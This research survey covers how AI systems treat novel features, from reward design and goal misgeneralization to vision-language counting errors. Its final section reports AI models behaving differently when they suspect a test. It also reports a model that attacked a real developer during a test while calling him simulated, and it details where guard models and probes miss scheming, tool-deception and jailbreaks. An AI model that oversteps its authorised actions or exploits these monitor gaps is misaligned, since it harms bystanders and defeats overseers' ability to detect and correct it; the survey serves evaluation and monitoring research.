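An agent that plans for the worst case avoids good new features as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. In the example above, if the red cells were gold worth 10 each, the robot would lose 26 points by going around them.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider it overly conservative to avoid a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should slow down or change lanes for an unknown object, but a vacuum cleaner can afford to try an unfamiliar floor. Their method, BROIL, maximises

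λ·(average reward) + (1 − λ)·(average reward in the worst few per cent of cases),

where the averages are over the rewards that the agent considers possible. The user chooses λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the short path scores −24 + 20λ and the long path −10, so the robot crosses the lava if λ is above 0.7.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a grid where a demonstration covered only part of the map and left the penalty for red cells uncertain. One version measured reward relative to the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells. It avoided red cells when λ was small and took a short cut through them when λ was large. Another version measured absolute reward and took a short cut even at λ = 0, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the short cut crossed fewer of them. BROIL does better than earlier methods on both average reward and bad cases, but Brown and colleagues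 say it doesn't guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts its objective to tasks with continuous states and actions.

### Asking the designer

A robot could avoid lava and still find the gold if it could ask Alice about unfamiliar terrain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) replaces the single reward that Alice writes with a series of questions. In one example, an agent buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 non-stop, and doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The agent then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her answer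 shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The agent asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the true reward. In tests with simulated answers, as few as five small questions, even chosen at random, led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method. With well-chosen questions, the agent often recovered the true reward completely.

Alice could reveal her view of overnight flights because the training set contained one, even though the agent would never have bought it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. Every reward function in a question leads to n_lava = 0, so no answer depends on w_lava. Newer methods of this type also have this limitation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses a linear reward and asks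 for preferences to narrow the range of possible weights. If none of the options contains lava, the answers place no limit on its weight.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore has the agent keep asking a person questions about the reward after deployment. The agent groups the environments it encounters into batches and selects a few questions for each batch. The person answers each question separately for every environment in the batch. Until it has learned the reward, the agent plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average.

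In one experiment, Liampas added new features with each of six batches. Each batch had five environments, with two questions per environment, for 60 answers in total. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the agent was still very uncertain, cautious planning almost halved the variance of its reward.

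These numbers probably overstate how well the method handles new features. Forty answers correspond to four batches, so the agent apparently performed optimally before the last features appeared, probably because it chose from a fixed set of candidate reward functions. Once answers about familiar features rule out all but one candidate, that candidate also supplies weights for features the agent has never encountered. If the weights were independent and could take any value, the agent could learn nothing about new features from familiar ones. The answers also all came from a program that knew the true reward, whereas a person might find the comparisons difficult.

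Early on, caution led the agent to take very safe routes with much lower rewards. In the extreme case, which Liampas calls "blindness to success", the agent ignores its goal and stays where rewards are certain. With a large enough penalty on variance, it might prefer a harmful action with a certain outcome to a useful one with an uncertain outcome.

### When a concept breaks down

A reward can also become ambiguous when two features that always occurred together in training occur separately in deployment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a CoinRun agent that was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere. If one feature for the coin and another for the right-hand end always have the same value, training determines only the sum of their weights, so a reward for the coin alone fits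 as well as a reward for the end alone.

In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, of Aligned AI, calls this kind of failure *model splintering*. It happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. In one of his examples, an AI system earns reward for images of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while images of unsmiling people have the word "sad". If the system learns to edit the text, it can write "happy" under an unsmiling face, and the training rewards don't determine whether it should earn reward for this.

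*Concept extrapolation* is Armstrong's name for extending a concept to such cases. The system first generates several extensions that all fit the training data. It then picks one, asks a person which was meant, or looks for a compromise. Unlabelled data from the new environment help with the first stage. Suppose every training image shows either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. The top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve in the image could explain the labels. Unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1 show that the two digits can vary separately, so the top digit and the bottom digit are the useful candidates.

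Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *CoinRun*. Their agent learned from ordinary levels and then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. A proprietary algorithm compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two possible rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two rewards. For another version, a person chose the correct reward after looking at one image for each, and the agent then trained on the new levels with that reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

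| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Coin reward, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than random moves to the right, so it probably collected most coins by accident. Averaging the two possible rewards raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points, and the human choice added about 6 more, though the final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check how it found the two rewards or whether it would do so in a more complex game.

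### Training on the ambiguous cases

If engineers can move the coin during training, an easier solution is to vary its position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying it within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for training of this kind. In the paper's example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose the total reward in a maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of reward on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployed mazes, the same mouse may lose up to 0.9 on average.

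Their alternative is to minimise the largest regret over all available mazes. An adversary keeps choosing mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best policy, so it soon finds those with the cheese outside the corner. If training comes within ε of the smallest achievable maximum regret, the policy is within ε of optimal for any mixture of the same mazes. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find such a policy.

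The guarantee holds only if training includes the ambiguous mazes and the reward in them is correct. Neither condition holds in Lavaland. The training map has no lava, and if Alice added some without changing her reward, the adversary would look for mistakes using a reward that still had no penalty for lava.

### One problem or several?

Averaging two rewards worked in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then run to the end. Filan notes that some extensions of a reward are exact opposites. For example, someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agrees that compromises fail between opposites, but would exclude sudden reversals without evidence for them. Deciding what to exclude relies on human judgement about which extensions are reasonable, much as worst-case planning relies on a prior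 for the lava weight. Armstrong also regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems, and thinks generating the right candidate is harder than choosing it.

Armstrong places all these cases on a continuum, from whether a car in a new colour is still a car to how the concept of energy carried over into the theory of relativity. One objection is that this combines separate problems. When a car drives onto ice, the environment has changed, but the features in the car's model may be the same. When a system replaces a simple theory of gases with a theory of atoms, the features in its model have changed, though the environment may not have. Engineers could prevent the first by restricting where the car drives and the second by restricting how the system updates its model. Filan asked whether work on images of happy faces would help to extend a concept such as legal equality. Armstrong replied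 that it might, and that people could find out only through practical experience.

CoinRun and Lavaland also differ in what the training data contain. In CoinRun, both the coin and the right-hand end occurred with reward, so an algorithm can extract each as a possible meaning of the reward. Lava never occurred with any reward. Unlabelled images from deployment can show that lava exists, but the possible values of its weight in the reward function still have to come from a prior or from someone who knows what lava does.

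## Do frontier models treat new features as familiar ones?

Nearly every picture of a rabbit shows two ears, so a model that counts the ears and a model that recognises the rabbit and recalls the usual number almost always give the same answer, just as rules A and B fit the same training data in the two-rule problem. To tell the two models apart, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair is normal, and the other is edited so that a familiar subject has gained or lost a part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a gecko with one leg. They asked 16 vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, to count the ears or the legs.

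The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on edited ones. In 77% of their errors on the edited images, the models gave the usual count. The edits were easy to see. People who saw each image for only a few seconds scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the edited ones, although these scores are majority votes of 25 people, so individuals probably made more mistakes. The models chose from four options, but their results were similar when they answered freely.

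The models included two recent closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on edited ones. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with public weights, had the highest accuracy on edited images, 64.6%. Within most model families, larger models did better than smaller ones. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because if one deployed image in ten had an unusual count, average accuracy would fall only from 91.6% to 87.4%.

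The drop was largest for subjects whose number of parts rarely varies. On edited images of insects and other crawling creatures, accuracy was 20%, and 73% of answers gave the usual count. For buildings, the figures were 82% and 9%, perhaps because features such as chimneys vary in number from one building to another. Counting difficulty probably explains some of this difference, since insects have more parts to count. Accuracy on edited images fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on normal images showed no such decline, which suggests that the models were often not counting there either.

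The models wrongly gave the usual count more often when an edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added one (22% to 36%). This is a concern for uses such as industrial inspection, where the fault may be a missing part.

### Older and newer image tests

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, had found the same effect in an earlier generation of models. They added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the correct answer for the original image. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.1%. They also redrew well-known optical illusions so that, for example, two circles that look different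 in size really were different. This reversed the correct answer to the usual question, and the models got it right only 23.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The older test was harder, so the gap between its 17% and the 49.5% in *CounterCount* doesn't show that newer models are better. Some of the altered logos were small, some of the legs were thin, and people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%.

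Both tests assume that every model expects the same answer. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that models agree on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, and that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in existing tests correctly without any image. They therefore ask each model every question twice, first without the image and then with it. Their main measure, the *prior adherence rate*, is

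(cases where the answer stays the same when the image is added) / (all cases),

counting only cases where the answer without the image was wrong. Their 4,500 images show things that are rare but real. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When the researchers asked what the boy had written, most of the models they tried answered 114.

| Model | Prior adherence rate | Accuracy on the same cases |
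|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |

These accuracies are well above the *CounterCount* average, but nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors repeat the answer that the model gave without the image. Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at overriding their expectations, but their totals mostly contradict this. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the rate falls from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest. Their conclusion better fits a narrower result, from measuring how much the image changed each open model's confidence in the correct answer. Larger models had more cases in which the image changed their confidence a lot, but no fewer in which it changed their confidence little.

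### Riddles without the trick

Language models make similar errors on text. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

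Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. One hundred people each answered six questions.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models applied a trick that the question didn't need in 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles. People most often made the opposite mistake and took real riddles literally. The comparison on real riddles is somewhat unfair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably read most of them. But people's results on the altered versions show that the questions still made sense. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% over both kinds.

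To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models solved a riddle more often the better they had memorised it (odds ratio 1.43), but solved its altered version less often (odds ratio 0.76). If the memorised riddles were just easier to understand, models should have solved both versions more often.

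Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models are making a reasonable bet, since almost every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. Both points can be true, because expecting a trick gives good average accuracy on text like the training data, and that average implies nothing about accuracy on questions that look the same but work differently.

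The problem was already severe in 2025. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered 158 simple text problems, written in Chinese and mostly at primary-school level. In one, two cars that originally drove towards each other now drive apart, but the question is still when they will meet. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fell from 86.5% on the originals to 22.7% on the altered versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 149 new variants of 25 classic logic puzzles. The models often recited the stock solution to the original puzzle.

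### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Fascendini and colleagues turned this off for all nine models, and Alzahrani and colleagues did so in their main test, so both sets of results describe answers given without this reasoning. The studies that did test reasoning found mixed effects on altered questions.

| Study | Model | Type of reasoning | Change in accuracy |
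|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of four models with public weights | Thinking mode | +3.8 points |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Prompt to think step by step | −8.2 points |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Thinking mode | +2.4 points |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking mode | −1.8 points |

In the second row, the prior adherence rate also rose, from 42.7% to 47.7%, so prompting the model to think step by step made it rely more on its priors. This result comes from one fairly small model that was not trained to reason at length.

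As reasoning got longer, accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered images rose to about 40% and then declined. This doesn't prove that long reasoning does harm, because models may write more about harder images. When o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge the image, its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent. However, it used these tools on only about 30% of the questions, so its overall accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%.

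None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 or any newer closed model with reasoning switched on, and stronger models have come out since. These models might do much better, especially if they inspected every image with tools.

### Features that the model never encodes

A model may never encode a new feature, may encode it but not use it, or may detect it but leave it out of the answer, and these failures need different remedies. If the model never encodes the feature, as when a trained network drops constant variables, no later check on its activations can help. In the other two cases, the activations still contain the information.

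*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a clear example of the first case in very small language models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters. Cacioli trained them on artificial sentences about made-up objects. Each noun always appeared with the same shape word, while the colour and texture words varied. He then gave the models eight nouns that were not in the training data.

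The models represented all the new nouns in nearly the same way. In the sixth layer, the average cosine similarity between the activations for two new nouns was about 0.999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For two trained nouns, it was 0.728. This happened because training had never shaped the new nouns' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents words. When Cacioli replaced them with embeddings of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735.

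A likely reason for the near-identical embeddings is that these models use the same numbers to read a word and to predict it. Each training step makes the words that did not come next slightly less probable. Words that never come next get only this kind of adjustment, so their embeddings all move in much the same direction.

This merging also fits the models' answers. Cacioli showed them one sentence that described a new noun and then asked for its shape. The correct shape rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 in the models' list of likely next words. But when he asked about a different new noun after the same sentence, that shape still ranked 4.33 on average. The models treated information about one new noun almost as if it applied to any other. Cacioli attributes this to the sentence pattern, which would have the same effect. (In his main test, the models scored at chance when they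 had to name the shape of a new noun without any description. That result proves little, because nothing in the test revealed the shape.)

Large language models don't have this problem with new names, because they usually split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, most of which have occurred in training. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the text implied but did not state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

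Qin and colleagues also found out how the models store this information. They ran a model on the description above and on a second one, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". The model answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the family tree, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If it had stored "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, it would have named Daisy as Eve's mother.

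The results fit a simple formula. If a(n, s) is the activation for name n in role s, then

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s).

The change from one role to another is therefore about the same for every name, including one the model has never encountered. This explains how a new name can work in a familiar structure without merging with an old one. This explanation doesn't extend to a new kind of relationship, because the model would have no φ_role for it.

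### Features that the model encodes but does not use

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those numbers together with the question. Vo and colleagues tested whether the encoder captures the number of an animal's legs by using a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to read off one property. The probe's accuracy at counting legs was 95.26%, whereas the five full models averaged 2.1% on animals with an extra leg. The two figures must come from different models, because the five full models are closed and outsiders can't read their activations. Even so, the result suggests that the encoder distinguishes a three-legged chicken from an ordinary one, and that the two are treated as the same only later, when the language model produces the answer.

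A system could in principle use this information to catch the error. But the people who build the probe have to train it on labelled examples of the property, so they must already know to check the legs. The probe could also have learned to recognise traces of image editing, since an image generator had added the extra legs.

Alzahrani and colleagues studied the same question through *attention*, which determines how much information the position producing a transformer's answer takes from each earlier position, including those that represent image patches. Each patch j has a score z_j and receives attention in proportion to e^(z_j). The counted parts received more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in one model and 19.6% in another. This is only a correlation, and clearer images might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

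The researchers therefore increased attention to the patches that showed the counted parts by replacing z_j with z_j + log α, which multiplies e^(z_j) by α. If those patches had 10% of the attention and α is 3, their share rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. In some versions, the researchers also hid the rest of the image from the same parts of the network. Across 14 models with public weights, accuracy on edited images rose by an average of 3.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.0 points.

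Since the intervention adds no information, Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models had some of the evidence but underused it. The gain is small compared with the 42-point drop, and even that gain is an optimistic estimate, because they tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. They also did not read the count directly from the activations, as a probe would. The experiment therefore shows that some errors come from underused evidence, but not how many.

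Recognising the subject seems to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the trigger must be in the image. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their images, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Only about half of the answers that changed from the usual one became correct, so the models also had trouble counting. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that different prompts about one subject, such as Harry Potter, lead to similar activations in certain layers of a language model. This may be part of the explanation, although they did not test altered subjects.

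If a model has the evidence but underuses it, pointing it to the right place should help. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models an additional view of the altered region, either cropped or enlarged. With the better of the two views, accuracy rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. For six models with public weights, the change ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.5. The researchers knew where each alteration was, so these figures don't show whether a model could find it by itself.

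### Changes that the model notices but does not report

A model might also detect a change, treat it as a typing error or a flawed image, and answer a corrected version of the question. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal wording. Without the statement, accuracy averaged 52.0 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Adding it raised accuracy on the altered problems by only about 5 points. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 22.7% to 26.3%, and OpenAI's o1 from 29.9% to 41.0%. Such corrections may therefore explain a fair share of o1's errors, but not most of them.

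Results on images were similar. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they could see. The models' accuracy on edited images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, while people scored about the same with and without the warning. Vo and colleagues instead showed the models examples of other animals with an extra leg. This did not help, and some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid.

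These experiments infer what a model noticed from how it responds to instructions. A model could notice a change and still ignore the instruction, so the results don't prove that it missed the change. They do show that asking for a literal answer helps little.

The models' wrong answers also contained few signs of doubt. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones. On the altered images, it gave the usual answer 51.3% of the time, and only 2.0% of its answers were unclear, evasive or wrong in some other way. The prompts deliberately reminded the model of the usual answer, so the error rate may be lower in normal use. But a system that passes a case to a person only when the model expresses doubt would miss almost all errors of this kind.

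### Unusual combinations and wholly new factors

Most of these tests combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. A model trained on images from the internet has seen rabbits, ears and groups of four, but rarely together. The tests therefore resemble the wet road at night, where training covered wetness and darkness separately, rather than a disease that no one has recorded. Some of the combinations may even have occurred in training, especially the rare but real scenes collected by Ma and colleagues. The results show that models merge rare combinations with common ones, which is enough to defeat a guarantee based on average accuracy, but they don't show how models treat a wholly new factor.

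Two experiments come somewhat closer. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. They invented the pattern for the test, so the models could not have memorised the right number. The models still counted the marks in the odd cell correctly only 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers matched the number the surrounding pattern implied. A model can therefore treat a new feature as fitting a pattern it picked up from the same image.

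Sun and colleagues took two types of MRI scan of the same patient's brain and replaced the tumour in one with the same tumour from the other, so that its brightness no longer fitted the surrounding tissue. Real scanners don't produce such images, so training data is unlikely to contain them. Averaged over eight models, an enlarged view of the tumour raised accuracy by 5.3 points and made the usual answer 10.5 points less common. Unclear or other wrong answers accounted for about half of that reduction. This may still be an improvement for a safety system, because an unclear answer at least gives a reason to consult a person.

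Training can reduce merging when someone can list the exceptions in advance. Ma and colleagues identified one model's strongest expectations, had Claude Opus 4.7 write 20 true sentences about exceptions to each, and trained the model on them. The trained model's prior adherence rate fell from 42.7% to 35.1%, and its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.0%. They kept the training sentences separate from the test, but Claude Opus 4.7 had also proposed the test scenes, so the two probably cover similar kinds of exception. An exception that neither the researchers nor Claude came up with would be missing from both.

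## Do safety tests and monitors carry over to failures they never included?

A safety test measures how often a model misbehaves in situations that testers designed. The model is being tested in every run, so the test data never include its behavior outside a test. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test therefore gets the same score as one that always behaves well.

The second model needn't be trying to deceive anyone. Tests may differ from ordinary use in wording, length or the tools on offer, and behaviour can depend on any of these. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, measure the gap as

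ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D its rate in contexts like ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. The test result is correct, but the claim is false.

Averaging more runs doesn't reveal the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this by comparing a model that always misbehaves in one kind of context and never in the other with a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two contexts, both models misbehave 50% of the time. To estimate ED, testers have to run the same tasks in both kinds of context and compare the results. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary version to run.

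Some conclusions from tests still hold when deployment differs from the test. If a model does something once in a test, it can do it, at least under those conditions. The test rate is also an upper limit on the deployment rate if the test conditions make the behaviour more likely than ordinary conditions do. A claim that the deployment rate equals the test rate, or stays below some threshold, needs evidence about the difference between test and deployment conditions.

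Some evidence suggests that models can tell tests from real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic read a model's internal activations and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. They also cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it.

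### When a model suspects a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

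This doesn't show that the model behaves worse in use. Considering that it might be in a test is different from believing it, and the model may behave the same way whatever it concludes. But the test provides little evidence about what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose testers run 500 cases and see no misbehaviour. At 95% confidence, the failure rate in cases like these is below 0.6%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 20 cases remain, and seeing no failures in those is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. That limit applies to ordinary use only if the model had no unwritten suspicions in the 20 cases and the cases otherwise resemble ordinary use.

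In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal states as well as its text. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on the size of the effect or whether it improved or worsened behaviour.

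*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. The second may have happened in an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an earlier model, had access to the real internet and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and wrote that this person was simulated.

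Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, doubt that this was an honest mistake. They resumed the task in a simulation and edited the model's notes to say, in up to 16 places, that the developer was a real outsider. The more edits they made, the more often Mythos 5 answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every sample. A safety test made up of direct questions would therefore have been misleading about how the model behaves during a long task.

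They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an unsanctioned attack in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

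### Monitors that meet an unfamiliar failure

Developers can also monitor a model while people use it. A *guard model* is a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones, but it too learns from examples of known failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* presents MOOD, a benchmark that tests how well monitors catch new kinds of failure. The researchers trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, then tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from that training set. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

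The table shows *recall*, the share of unsafe conversations that a monitor flags, for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. The other columns add detectors that score how unusual a conversation is. One detector uses Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's activations, and the other uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns the text a low probability.

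| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Inventing a tool, or hiding that one failed | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Concealing the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
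| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model's recall falls from 90.8% on familiar failures to an average of 31.3% on new ones, and the detectors recover only about 8 percentage points. Among the new failures, recall is high for controlling behaviour, which may resemble the harmful intent in the training conversations, and close to zero for insecure code and deception about tools.

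The tool failures are an example of a constant variable. In the training set, every tool call succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard model learned to treat tool use as safe. When a call fails in the test and the assistant claims that it worked, the guard model flags the conversation 0.6% of the time, less often than it flags familiar safe conversations. Perplexity doesn't help because it averages over the whole conversation, and only a few words are unusual.

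The gain is also small because the detector works on activations that training has shaped. In a guard model built on Qwen2.5, the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and those for some of the new failures fell along the same line. The researchers suggest that the model had lost distinctions that didn't matter in its training set, much as image classifiers trained on a single domain do.

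The detectors also flag harmless inputs that differ from their training data. The researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the monitors' training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combined with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. If 5% of a service's safe conversations were in such a language, the share of safe conversations flagged would rise from 1% to about 6%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering the monitor's average recall. Once developers notice a harmless new feature, they can therefore prevent most of the false alarms it causes by adding a few examples.

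To test whether more varied training data helps a guard model generalise, the researchers trained one on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. They compared its results with the combined detections of six guard models, each trained on just one of the six. The single model caught more cases of scheming and concealed tool use, but for most of the other failures the two approaches did about equally well. Larger guard models also had higher recall, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the best combination of detectors matched or beat a guard model about 20 times its size without them.

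### Probes on longer or different inputs

Monitoring every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of compute. A probe takes far less because it reads activations the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and training on long inputs took over ten times the computing resources.

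Part of the problem was how the probes combined their scores. A simple probe computes w·x for the activations x at each position in the text and averages the results, so a signal from a small part of a long text gets lost. Weighting positions by attention instead raised too many false alarms on long texts. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum, which improved results on long inputs even though the probes had trained only on short ones. They knew that length would change, so they could choose a formula less sensitive to it. Good results across other shifts also required varied training data, and they say their methods don't fully solve jailbreaks or conversations with many turns.

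They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies a case alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to the language model. The combination passed on about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. The language model can help with a new feature only if the probe's score falls in the middle range. If the probe gives a new kind of harmful request a very low score, the request never reaches the language model.

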